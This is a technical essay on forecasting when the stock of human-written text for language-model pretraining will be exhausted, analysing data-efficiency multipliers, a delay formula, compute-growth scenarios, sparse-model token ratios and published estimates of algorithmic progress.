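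Repetition is the main data-efficiency method that has been tested on more text. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* that repetition becomes more valuable as the dataset grows. They prove this for linear regression, a much simpler problem than language modelling. With N examples and a constant, well-chosen learning rate, the avoidable error falls as log(N)/N after one pass and as 1/N after many. One pass therefore needs a dataset larger by a factor proportional to log N to match the error after many passes, and that factor is the ceiling on the multiplier from repetition. In language-model runs of up to 200 billion repeated tokens, the number of epochs at which the benefit levelled off also rose in line with log N.

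A ceiling proportional to log N would rise by about half between 1.6 billion and 40 trillion tokens, but the logarithm in the proof comes from the constant learning rate. Yan and colleagues note that with a decaying rate, which is standard for language models, the ceiling is at most a constant. The result also concerns repetition alone, and if repetition works better at scale, the baseline improves too. It therefore supports the repetition factor already in the stock more than any gain on top of it.

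*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* suggests the opposite, since repetition became less valuable in its runs as the corpus grew, even with weight decay values as high as 1.6. The studies may disagree partly because they hold different things fixed. Chai and Xiong find that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, and that model size otherwise hardly matters. By this formula, a larger dataset can be repeated more times if model size stays fixed, but not if the model grows along with the dataset.

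There is less evidence for the other methods. The largest test of ensembling used 4 billion tokens, in the continued training on mathematics, where Kim and colleagues found that weight decay did not help. Kazdan and colleagues repeated their search for documents with similar meanings on 44 million fully synthetic documents. Near-duplicates began to increase faster than the trend at about a tenth of the corpus size at which this happened with real web text. A multiplier for rephrasing could therefore shrink sooner than one for ensembling as the corpus grows.

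### Target

A multiplier measured in loss on web text may overstate or understate the gain in a particular ability. One check is to divide the improvement in benchmark scores by the number of doublings of text the multiplier represents. In the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, rephrasing, stitched rephrasing and latent thoughts raised average accuracy by 5%, 6% and 9%, with multipliers of 1.48, 1.64 and 1.80, or 8 to 11% per doubling. In the 2025 paper, the best ensemble gained about 9% on the same three benchmarks with a multiplier of 3.75, or a little under 5% per doubling.

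If both papers express accuracy gains in the same way, a doubling from synthetic text raised accuracy on these benchmarks about twice as much as a doubling from ensembling, possibly because of the outside generator. Synthetic text also helped more on some material than the web-text multiplier suggests. On long computer science papers, stitched rephrasing and latent thoughts lowered the loss by 0.14 and 0.19, while on web text the better of the two lowered it by only 0.07 more than simple rephrasing did.

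Other results are mixed. The masked copies in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* improved six of eight benchmark measures at 1.4 billion parameters, but accuracy on the other two fell by about 0.1 points. The method also lowered the loss on computer code at all five model sizes, with settings tuned only on web text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* finds that loss on code and medical text rises as repeated text replaces unique text, so a multiplier that relies on many epochs may be too high for a developer who cares most about those fields.

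The choice of recipe can also depend on the target. In the 2025 experiments, overfitting began to hurt benchmark scores only after about twice as many epochs as it took to hurt loss. A developer who tunes a recipe on loss may therefore stop training too early to get the abilities they want.

### A discounting worksheet

The worksheet applies the checks to the 5.17 multiplier for ensembling. The inputs come from the experiments, but choosing among them requires judgement, and the columns are not statistical confidence limits.

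| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported multiplier | 5.17 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Replace the fitted limit with a trained result | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5.17 |
| Overlap: multiply by b/r | 2.3 | 3.75 | 5.17 |
| Compute: use the version developers could afford | 1 | 1.9 | 3.75 |
| Scale: divide by the expected decline | 1 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Target: adjust if the ability is known | 1 | 1.5 | 3.75 |

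The low column assumes that repetition is worth a factor of 3, instead of the 5 assumed in the stock, and that no version of the recipe fits within developers' compute budgets before the text runs out. The central column allows one model with 3 parameters per token. Training it on 100 trillion unique tokens would take nearly 30 times the forecast compute budget, so even this case relies on compute growing for two or three years past the exhaustion date. The next row divides by 1.3 as a mild discount for the signs of decline at larger scale, which corresponds to an exponent about 0.005 lower than the baseline's. The high column assumes that a five-model ensemble comes within the compute budget and keeps its full advantage. The target row makes no adjustment because the evidence points in both directions, but a forecaster interested only in code might use a lower value.

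The same steps apply to other multipliers. The 12.9 from the Slowrun work falls to 3.2 after the overlap check and requires even more compute, so it doesn't justify going above the range for ensembling. The overlap check leaves the 1.48 to 1.80 for synthetic text unchanged, but the outside generator and the earlier onset of near-duplicates justify a range of 1 to 1.8, with perhaps 1.3 in the middle. Training for four or five epochs has a multiplier of 1 because the stock already includes it.

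## Turning a one-time multiplier into years

Converting a multiplier into years takes one line of algebra and a growth rate, which is the harder part because it depends on how fast compute grows. The number of years also depends on whether developers use the efficiency gain to save text or to train larger models.

### The delay formula

The condition for exhaustion has so far treated the effective stock as constant. If the stock S₀ grows by a factor s each year, the largest training set matches it when

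D₀ × g^t = S₀ × s^t

Solving for t gives log(S₀/D₀) / (log g − log s). Multiplying the stock by m adds log m to the numerator, so exhaustion comes later by

delay = log m / (log g − log s)

This formula doesn't include the stock or the size of today's training sets, so two forecasters whose estimates of the stock differ tenfold should still agree on how many years a fivefold gain adds, provided they expect the same growth. The delay is the time demand takes to grow by a further factor of m, relative to the stock, after the original exhaustion date, so growth before that date doesn't affect it.

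The table applies the formula to the growth range in the 2024 forecast, using the unrounded rates of 0.27, 0.38 and 0.48 orders of magnitude a year. In the last column, the stock grows by 10% a year, the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range.

| Multiplier | Demand grows 1.9-fold | Demand grows 2.4-fold | Demand grows 3.0-fold | 2.4-fold, stock grows 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years | 0.9 years |
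| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

At the central growth rate, each doubling of the multiplier m adds about 0.8 years, whether m goes from 1 to 2 or from 15 to 30. At the 3.7-fold growth per year that Epoch AI gives elsewhere for language datasets, a tenfold gain would add only 1.8 years.

The logarithm also shrinks the effect of errors in the multiplier. An error of 0.02 in the loss makes the multiplier uncertain by 7%, which moves the date by about four weeks. Uncertainty about scale matters much more. A multiplier of 3.75 measured on 200 million tokens could be anything from 2.2 to 6.4 at 40 trillion, and the dates at the two ends of that range are 1.2 years apart.

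The formula assumes that demand grows at a constant rate, but in the 2024 forecast, demand grows more slowly after 2030 because compute does. The formula therefore understates delays that run well into the 2030s. It also assumes a fixed, one-time gain, so a multiplier that rises every year needs a different calculation.

### Three published shifts

Epoch AI has published several changes to its exhaustion date and the change in the amount of text that caused each one, so the formula can be tested against them.

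One case is overtraining, or training a model on more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal. Villalobos and colleagues consider a fivefold increase in that ratio, which at the same compute makes the model √5 (about 2.24) times smaller and the training set √5 times larger. By the formula, this brings exhaustion forward by 0.9 years, compared with one year in the paper. For hundredfold overtraining, which takes ten times as much text, the formula gives 2.6 years, and Epoch AI's published date moves from 2028 to 2025.

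Villalobos and colleagues estimate that non-public text would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They add the 2 quadrillion tokens on closed platforms and in messaging apps to an upper estimate of the indexed web, about 1 quadrillion. That triples the stock, which the formula converts into a delay of 1.3 years. Adding the same tokens to their median estimate of 510 trillion multiplies the stock by nearly five and gives 1.8 years. The published figure falls between these two results.

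The largest shift is the revision of the forecast. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that high-quality language data would run out before 2026, which Epoch AI later summarized as 2024. The paper's 2024 version moved the date to 2028. Epoch AI attributes the change to a fivefold increase in the estimated stock, after researchers found that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, and a further factor of 2 to 5 for repeating data in training. Together these enlarge the stock 10 to 25 times, which the formula converts into 2.6 to 3.7 years, slightly less than the published four-year shift. The headline stock estimates rose 30-fold, from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, which gives 3.9 years.

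Epoch AI changed the demand model at the same time, which confounds this test, but the change may have mattered little. The original forecast that 10 trillion tokens would run out in 2024 implies that the largest training set would reach that size that year. The newer forecast starts from the same figure, so the two demand curves meet at the original exhaustion date, and the delay depends only on growth after it.

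All three comparisons use dates rounded to a year or half a year, so they couldn't reveal a small error. They also come from Epoch AI's own models, so they show that the formula is a good shortcut for the full simulation, but they are not evidence that demand will grow 2.4-fold a year.

### Repetition and learning more per token

The formula assumes that a developer who gets m times as much from each token will want 1/m as many tokens. This is about right for repetition, because four epochs on a text take as much compute as one epoch on four times as much fresh text. Repetition therefore supplies the tokens a training run needs without reducing the compute needed to process each one.

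Experiments support this up to a point. Chai and Xiong held the unique text fixed and found that, as compute grew, the best model size and number of epochs each rose roughly as its square root. The ratio of processed tokens to parameters stayed between 16 and 24, close to the roughly 25 that is optimal for fresh text under their fit. Moving from one epoch to four therefore takes about 16 times the compute. Demand growth of 2.4-fold a year implies compute growth of about 5.8-fold a year, so a developer reaches four epochs in 1.6 years, which is also the delay for m = 4.

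That pattern ends when more epochs stop lowering the loss. As that point approaches, the law from Muennighoff and colleagues favours more epochs, while the law from Lovelace and colleagues favours larger models.

Other methods, such as stronger weight decay at an unchanged model size, let a model learn more from each token at no extra compute. These methods change both the best model size and the amount of text the model needs, and the published forecasts do not cover how this affects the exhaustion date. The result below is a new, unpublished derivation from the scaling law.

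With such a method, the developer minimizes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(mD)^β

subject to C = 6ND. Writing D′ for the effective data mD turns the constraint into 6ND′ = mC. This is the ordinary problem with m times the compute, so the developer should respond as if its budget had grown m-fold, which means enlarging the model as well as the effective data.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025), a paper on models that predict the forces between atoms, states the standard solution. For language models it is

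N* = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α+β)). A gain of m replaces B with B/m^β, which multiplies G by m^(β/(α+β)). The best model becomes larger by that factor, and the number of raw tokens it needs falls by the same factor:

fall in demand for raw text = m^(β/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, this is the square root of m. With the rounded values from Hoffmann and colleagues, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is 0.45. The delay is then 0.45 times as long, so a tenfold gain postpones exhaustion by 1.2 years instead of 2.6, and a fivefold gain by 0.8 years instead of 1.8.

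Training a model with 20 trillion parameters on 400 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If data efficiency improves fourfold and the exponents are equal, the best use of the same compute is a model with 40 trillion parameters trained on 200 trillion tokens. This halves the demand for tokens, which then takes 0.8 years to grow back to 400 trillion, compared with the 1.6 years the full formula would have given.

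The shorter delay ends when the best training run for the available compute again needs more text than exists. By then, the developer has a better model than the old trend projected. The full delay is how long the text can support the models that the old trend projected, at their originally planned sizes. In the example, a developer could match the loss of the original 20-trillion-parameter model using 100 trillion tokens and a quarter of the original compute. A forecaster estimating when text will start to constrain developers should use the shorter delay if the gain requires no extra compute. A forecaster estimating when progress will fall behind the old trend should use at least the full delay, since developers could extend it by using the saved compute to train larger models.

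Many of the methods with large reported multipliers lie outside both cases, because they raise compute by more than they raise effective data. Suppose a method takes k times the compute per unique token. The same algebra gives a fall in raw demand of

m^(β/(α+β)) × k^(α/(α+β))

Setting k = 1 gives the square-root result, and setting k = m gives the full factor of m, as with repetition. When k exceeds m, demand falls by a factor of more than m, but only because the method wastes compute. The run performs no better than an ordinary one with m/k of the budget, so a developer with fresh text left has no reason to use the method.

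Simple rephrasing is a method of this kind. It has a multiplier of 1.48 and uses about four times its baseline's training compute. It would help after the text ran out, but a developer relying on it would trail the old trend by a factor of 2.7 in compute, or about half a year at recent growth rates.

### Slower growth in compute

At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, demand for text grows as the square root of compute. Epoch AI estimates, in figures updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Demand for text would therefore grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year, slightly below the 2.4 from the regression on dataset sizes.

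Growth at that pace is expensive. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026, while their cost rises about 2.35-fold a year. If costs keep rising at that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI becomes far more profitable. Once budgets stop rising, compute can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which he estimates is rising 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's current estimate is slightly higher, at 1.49-fold.

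In the comments on Nesov's post, one reader argued for 1.56-fold annual growth, the product of 1.3-fold growth in chip production and a 1.2-fold improvement in hardware. A smaller slowdown could come sooner, when training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs make little economic sense. Fivefold annual growth in training compute would then fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

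| Growth in compute | Assumption | Growth in demand | Delay for m = 2 | Delay for m = 5 | Delay for m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Trend since 2020 | 2.24-fold | 0.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 3.6-fold | Training runs stop getting longer | 1.89-fold | 1.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 1.56-fold | Budgets level off, chip production keeps growing | 1.25-fold | 3.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| 1.49-fold | Budgets level off, Epoch AI's rate for chips | 1.22-fold | 3.5 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
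| 1.4-fold | Budgets level off, Nesov's rate for chips | 1.18-fold | 4.1 | 9.6 | 13.7 |

The lower rows apply only if growth has already slowed by the original exhaustion date. Suppose the stock would have run out at the start of 2028, and demand grows 2.4-fold a year until the start of 2029 and 1.18-fold a year after that. A twofold gain still lasts only 0.8 years because it is used up before the slowdown begins. A fivefold gain lasts 5.4 years, and a tenfold gain lasts 9.5.

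An earlier slowdown would also delay the exhaustion date. If growth had dropped to 1.18-fold a year in mid-2026, a training set of 33 trillion tokens would have taken until about 2039 to reach the stock of 300 trillion, even without a new method.

The stock's growth also matters more when demand grows slowly. Villalobos and colleagues could set it aside because doubling the stock's growth rate from 10% to 20% for ten years adds only about 0.4 orders of magnitude, or roughly one year's growth in demand at the historical rate. If demand grows by only 18% a year, the same addition equals about five years' growth. If the stock also grows by 10% a year, a tenfold gain lasts more than 30 years, so the result depends almost entirely on the web's growth rate, which nobody has measured well.

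The drop to 1.4-fold is probably too abrupt. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the slowdown will be more gradual, with each tenfold increase in scale adding about a year between planning a project and deploying the model. It estimates that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It also projects that training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if companies devote more of their chips to training. For an exhaustion date around 2028, the table's upper rows therefore seem more suitable for small multipliers, and values between the upper and lower rows seem more suitable for large ones.

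### Sparse models and the level of demand

The square-root rule also needs a value for the number of tokens per parameter, and 20 may be too low for current designs. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Training compute then depends on the *active* parameters, those that process a given token, and not on the total. With r tokens per active parameter, a compute-optimal run needs

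D = √(rC/6)

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained such models with up to 98% of the experts inactive. For a given compute budget, the best sparse model had more total parameters than the best ordinary (dense) one but fewer active parameters, which left compute for more tokens. Nesov reads from their plots that r is about three times the dense value when one expert in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is. Meta's Llama 3 report found about 40 tokens per parameter optimal for a dense model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so he arrives at 120 and 240 for the sparse models.

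The table converts these ratios into trillions of tokens. The years for the first two budgets are Nesov's.

| Training compute | r = 20 | r = 120 | r = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP (2026) | 115 | 280 | 400 |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP (2028–2029) | 410 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 5 × 10^29 FLOP | 1,300 | 3,200 | 4,500 |

On these numbers, the sparsest run possible in 2026 would already need more than the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. Nesov notes that five passes over the 36 to 40 trillion training tokens of Qwen3 or Llama 4 Scout would supply up to 200 trillion. For the 1,400 trillion, he suggests repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but doubts this would work well. Even under the 2023 repetition law, which overstates the value of repeated data at high epoch counts, 14 epochs are worth only 9.8 times the unique text, or 980 trillion tokens.

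Correcting r moves the exhaustion date less than the size of the correction suggests. If demand grows 2.4-fold per year, raising r from 20 to 240 multiplies demand by √12, or about 3.5, and brings exhaustion forward by 1.4 years. Raising r to 120 brings it forward by one year. A given multiplier still delays exhaustion by the same number of years, because a constant r changes the level of demand but not its growth rate.

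Abnar and colleagues ran the experiments behind the correction with budgets of only 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP, so even the 2026 estimate extrapolates more than a millionfold. Their fitted formula explains 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it but only 68% in the held-out runs with 98% sparsity. They also found that if memory limits total parameters, the best sparsity level falls as the compute budget grows, which would bring r back down.

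Ratios from actual training runs are easier to check. Since r = 6D²/C, we can calculate r from the compute and token counts that Epoch AI lists. It is 40 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model. Among the sparse models, it is about 100 for Llama 4 Behemoth, 400 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1,600 for Qwen3-235B. Developers do train sparse models on far more text per active parameter than dense ones, although part of the increase is deliberate overtraining to make the models cheaper to run.

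A forecaster might project demand from disclosed training-set sizes, including those of these models. Such a projection already includes the effect of sparsity, so adding Nesov's correction would count that effect twice. The correction belongs only in a projection that starts from compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter.

Sources disagree about the dense ratio. Nesov's reference points, 20 tokens per parameter at 6 × 10^23 FLOP and 40 at 4 × 10^25, suggest that it rises with compute. *Skaling* (2026) finds that it falls, as compute to the power −0.11 under the paper's scaling law and slightly faster in estimates that use no such formula. Extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, these fits give 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, whereas a scaling law of the usual form, fitted to the same data, gives about 380. The difference between 30 and 380 shifts the forecast exhaustion date by about a year and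 a half, as much as the whole correction for sparsity. The trend in the ratio has little effect on the delay from a data-efficiency gain. If the ratio falls as *Skaling* suggests, fivefold annual growth in compute raises data demand 2.05-fold a year, instead of 2.24-fold at a constant ratio, and a tenfold gain delays exhaustion by 3.2 years instead of 2.9.

In 2026 Nesov extended his estimate to a run of 5 × 10^29 FLOP. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the ideal model would have 19 trillion active parameters and train on 4,500 trillion tokens. He thinks developers might find 180 trillion unique tokens, half of them not text, which is 1/25 of what that model needs. He proposes making the model five times larger, with 93 trillion active parameters, and training it for five epochs. This uses the same compute because the fivefold increase in model size and the five epochs together offset the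 25-fold shortage.

Splitting a shortage this way has some experimental support. In three tests, Lovelace and colleagues compared models sized by the ordinary scaling law, which trained for 8 to 12 epochs on the available text, with models sized by their own law, which were 1.8 to 3.1 times larger and trained for three to five epochs. The larger models had lower perplexity in all three tests. With 250 million unique tokens, for example, a model with 700 million parameters trained for five epochs reached a perplexity of 22.9, compared with 25.3 for one with 280 million parameters trained for 12 epochs.

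But those runs used at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and none had a 25-fold shortage. Nesov's model would have about 1.9 unique tokens per active parameter. Chai and Xiong found the lowest loss at about four epochs with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, so five may be slightly too many. Their models were dense, and it is unclear whether active or total parameters determine how soon a sparse model overfits.

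Five epochs on 180 trillion tokens provide the equivalent of at most 900 trillion tokens, a fifth of the 4,500 trillion that the ideal run needs. Another method would close the gap with a multiplier of 5 if it used compute in proportion to its gain, as repetition does. By the square-root rule, a method that added no compute would need a multiplier of about 25, because the developer would use much of the gain to train a larger model.

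## How forecasts have treated growth in data efficiency

The delays calculated so far assume a one-time gain in data efficiency. But researchers keep finding better methods. If the effective-data multiplier rises by a factor h every year, the effective stock keeps growing as developers use more data, and if h is high enough, their use never reaches the stock. Epoch AI left this growth out of the exhaustion dates it forecast in 2022 and 2024, but both times relied on it when judging how serious the shortage would be.

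### What the two forecasts assumed

In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues assumed that trends in data production and use would continue without major innovations in data efficiency. They called these assumptions unrealistic. They wrote that data efficiency was crucial for predicting how much text developers would need, but that researchers understood it too poorly to forecast it in detail.

They did expect data efficiency to improve, because unlabelled data had never been scarce enough to give anyone much reason to economize on it, and many easy improvements probably remained. They saw early signs of progress in models that look up passages in a database and in EfficientZero, which learns video games from little play.

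Some of the team also estimated the probability that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, with a geometric mean of 20%. The same forecast had high-quality text running out before 2026, so the team evidently expected some way around the shortage to work. The poll can't be used to derive a value of h, because the 20% also reflects synthetic data, lower-quality text and every other remedy.

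The 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues came closer to quantifying growth in data efficiency. They cited *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.8. Some of that reduction comes from using data more efficiently, but they didn't know how much, and their projected dates don't include any gains in data efficiency. They still thought data efficiency might be improving fast enough to make up for the exhaustion of the text stock. It was one of their reasons, along with transfer learning and synthetic data, for concluding that the field would probably overcome the bottleneck. They expected little from data selection.

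The 0.4 figure measures savings in compute, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.38 orders of magnitude by which training sets grow each year. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a training recipe that cuts compute by a factor of 2.5 cuts the text needed by a factor of only √2.5, or about 1.6.

Leaving an unmeasured quantity out of the dates was reasonable, but it means the median of 2028 and the optimistic conclusion don't come from the same model. Readers therefore can't tell how fast efficiency would have to improve for the conclusion to hold.

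### Adding growth to the formula

If the multiplier starts at 1 and rises by a factor h each year, the largest training set matches the effective stock when

D₀ × g^t = S × s^t × h^t

where s is the yearly growth factor of the stock, as before. Solving for t gives

t = log(S/D₀) / (log g − log s − log h)

The 2024 forecast has S/D₀ = 30. The table holds the stock constant and uses three growth rates for demand: the central rate of 2.4-fold and both ends of its range. The last column gives the multiplier that would have accumulated by the exhaustion date at the central rate.

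| h | Demand grows 1.9-fold | Demand grows 2.4-fold | Demand grows 3.0-fold | Multiplier by then, at 2.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2032 | 2029 | 2028 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 2040 | 2031 | 2029 | 19 |
| 2.0 | No date | 2043 | 2032 | About 400,000 |
| 2.4 | No date | No date | 2039 | – |

Errors in h matter much more than errors in a one-time gain, because h shrinks the denominator. At the central rate, raising h from 1.2 to 1.5 adds a little over two years, and raising it from 1.5 to 2 adds more than eleven. A forecaster who is unsure of h should report a median date and the probability that the crossing never happens, because an average date has no meaning if some outcomes are "never".

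The last column is a reason not to take the late dates literally. For exhaustion to come as late as 2043, methods would have to learn 400,000 times as much from each token as today's do. The largest multiplier measured by loss so far is about 13, against a weak baseline. Even the 2031 date requires a usable gain of 19, which is larger than any in the experiments.

Late crossing dates also assume that demand keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, which would need more compute than anyone expects to be able to buy. If demand growth drops to 1.18-fold a year at the start of 2029, as in the scenario where budgets level off, a modest h can be enough to prevent a crossing. If efficiency grows 1.2-fold a year, a crossing still occurs in late 2028, just before the slowdown, but growth of 1.25-fold a year prevents it.

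The formula counts every improvement in full. But when a method needs no extra compute, developers also enlarge their models, so raw demand falls only by a factor of h to the power 0.45. An h of 2 then moves the exhaustion date to 2030 instead of 2043, and data efficiency would have to grow about 7-fold a year for text never to run out.

### Whether the trend already contains the gain

Between 2010 and 2024, developers enlarged their training sets 2.4-fold a year while also adopting better methods. If efficiency rose by a factor of h₀ a year over that period, effective data grew by a factor of g × h₀ a year. If this pattern continues, raw training sets will keep growing 2.4-fold a year while efficiency improves at its usual pace, and exhaustion will come in 2028 as forecast. On this reading, efficiency gains shift the exhaustion date only if their pace changes, so h/h₀ replaces h in the formula.

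The next table compares the two ways of counting, with an h₀ of 1.5 chosen for illustration.

| Future h | All improvement counts | Only improvement beyond 1.5 a year counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 1.2 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 1.5 | 2031 | 2028 |
| 2.0 | 2043 | 2030 |
| 2.4 | No date | 2032 |

If the trend already reflects past gains in data efficiency, text would run out sooner with a slowdown in research, because developers would need even more raw text to maintain the same rate of progress.

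Data-efficiency gains should be counted differently in the two halves of the 2024 forecast. One half extrapolates from the size of past training sets, which already reflects past gains, so only improvement faster than in the past should postpone its date. The other half converts compute into tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues measured with 2022 methods. That ratio doesn't include later gains, so they should be counted separately.

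Villalobos and colleagues had in mind a decent argument in 2022 for expecting growth in data efficiency to accelerate somewhat, which is that scarcity gives people a reason to work directly on reducing how much text models need. The NanoGPT Slowrun contest is the closest thing to a test of that idea, but much of its rapid improvement came from extra compute, which will also become scarce.

### How Ho and colleagues estimate h

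The main attempt to measure growth in data efficiency is the study behind the figure of 0.4. Ho and colleagues assembled results for 231 language models, with evaluations from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. They then fitted the scaling law with one addition. A model's parameters and tokens both become more effective the later its publication date, at constant exponential rates. For data,

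D_eff = D × exp((β_year/β_data) × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year and β_data the exponent on data. β_year describes how fast the data term of the loss falls from year to year if the amount of data stays the same. The yearly growth factor is therefore

h = exp(β_year/β_data)

The estimates are 0.036 for β_year and 0.040 for β_data, which make h about 2.5. The data term falls by 3.5% a year at a constant amount of text. Because the exponent is small, a developer using unchanged methods would need 2.5 times as much text to get the same reduction. The same calculation for parameters gives growth of only 1.06-fold a year, so almost all the measured progress is in the use of data. That progress slightly outpaces the growth in training sets, so a forecast that gave full credit for every improvement would show the text never running out.

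The estimate is far too uncertain to support that. The 95% interval for β_year runs from −0.002 to 0.080, which puts h between 0.95 and 7.4 if the exponent is unchanged. Neither yearly rate, for data or for parameters, is statistically significant on its own. Developers enlarged their models and training sets while they improved their methods, so the fit can't separate the two rates well. A higher value for one goes with a lower value for the other, and only the combined gain in compute is reasonably stable. When Ho and colleagues added a separate term for the *transformer*, the network design behind nearly all current language models, the point estimates for data and parameters changed to about 6.7 and 0.64. Taken literally, the second figure means that models used their parameters about a third less efficiently each year.

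The optimal amount of raw text for a given compute budget can fall or rise, depending on whether an efficiency gain applies to data or to parameters. Under the scaling-law solution used earlier, a 2.5-fold gain in data efficiency that needs no extra compute reduces this amount by a factor of 1.5. A 2.5-fold gain in parameter efficiency increases it by a factor of about 1.7, because developers can use a smaller model and spend the saved compute on more tokens.

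In the NeurIPS version of *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compute efficiency doubles every 6.1 months, compared with 8.4 months in the earlier version. Ho and colleagues omit parameter efficiency from their breakdown of progress because its share is almost always 0%. If that were right, h would be nearly 4. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho later called this breakdown "pretty weak evidence" because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes assigned most of the gain to parameter efficiency instead.

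A more basic problem for text forecasts is that the method can't distinguish between using text more efficiently and using higher-quality text. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of a web crawl, and each remaining token is worth three of the old ones. Measured data efficiency has tripled, but the crawl now supplies only 30% of the effective tokens it did before. The effective stock also already includes an allowance for filtering. Any part of h that comes from discarding poor text should therefore be left out of the formula.

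### The transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain in compute efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the improvements and the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

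The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs did, so their advantage widened as training runs grew. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the total gain is 3,360-fold:

- The change from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352.
- The Chinchilla rebalancing accounts for 3.7. This is the move to the ratio of tokens to parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and it takes its name from their 70-billion-parameter model.
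- Everything else accounts for about 2.6.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the rebalancing make up 88% of the total.

The rebalancing was one of the larger improvements in compute efficiency of the period, but it brought text exhaustion closer because it increased the amount of text used in training. Earlier advice had led developers to train very large models on little text. Google's PaLM was trained on only 1.44 tokens per parameter, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the new ratio cuts the compute needed at PaLM's scale by a factor of 4. At 20 tokens per parameter, matching PaLM with a quarter of its compute takes about 1.9 times as much text. A developer who keeps PaLM's full compute budget would use 3.7 times as much.

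The transformer probably reduced the amount of text models need, but developers have already adopted it, so it can't provide that saving again. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured growth rate depends on the baseline. Efficiency appears to rise 63% a year if they compare a series of ever larger modern transformers, with mixtures of experts, to an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary dense transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The second comparison is closer to what h should describe, because a forecast starts from today's training sets, which are already used to train transformers.

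These results also link h to compute. If some efficiency gains grow only because training runs do, a slowdown in compute reduces both the demand for text and the growth in efficiency, so a forecaster who lowers g for that reason should also lower h.

The evidence also has weaknesses. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and the comparison with LSTMs extrapolates over roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets and left data selection out of their total, although they cite estimates that it gives gains of up to threefold. Ho and colleagues' total is 6.5 times as large, and better data may explain some of the difference.

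### Newer estimates

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested datasets directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset, from GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText to OLMo-2's recipe and UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different training texts aren't comparable.

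Over the six years, the newer collections made training 12 times as compute-efficient (1.51-fold a year), and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient (1.24-fold a year). Both changes together made it about 15 times as compute-efficient (1.57-fold a year), far less than the 44 times expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

Most of the collections are different selections from the same archive, Common Crawl. Patel and Han point out that curation can improve a fixed body of text only so far. They also suspect that curation matters less for large models, because poor text harms them less and they would have to repeat a heavily filtered collection dozens of times. The 1.24 for recipes is therefore the better guide to h, although experiments this small may miss improvements that appear only at larger scales.

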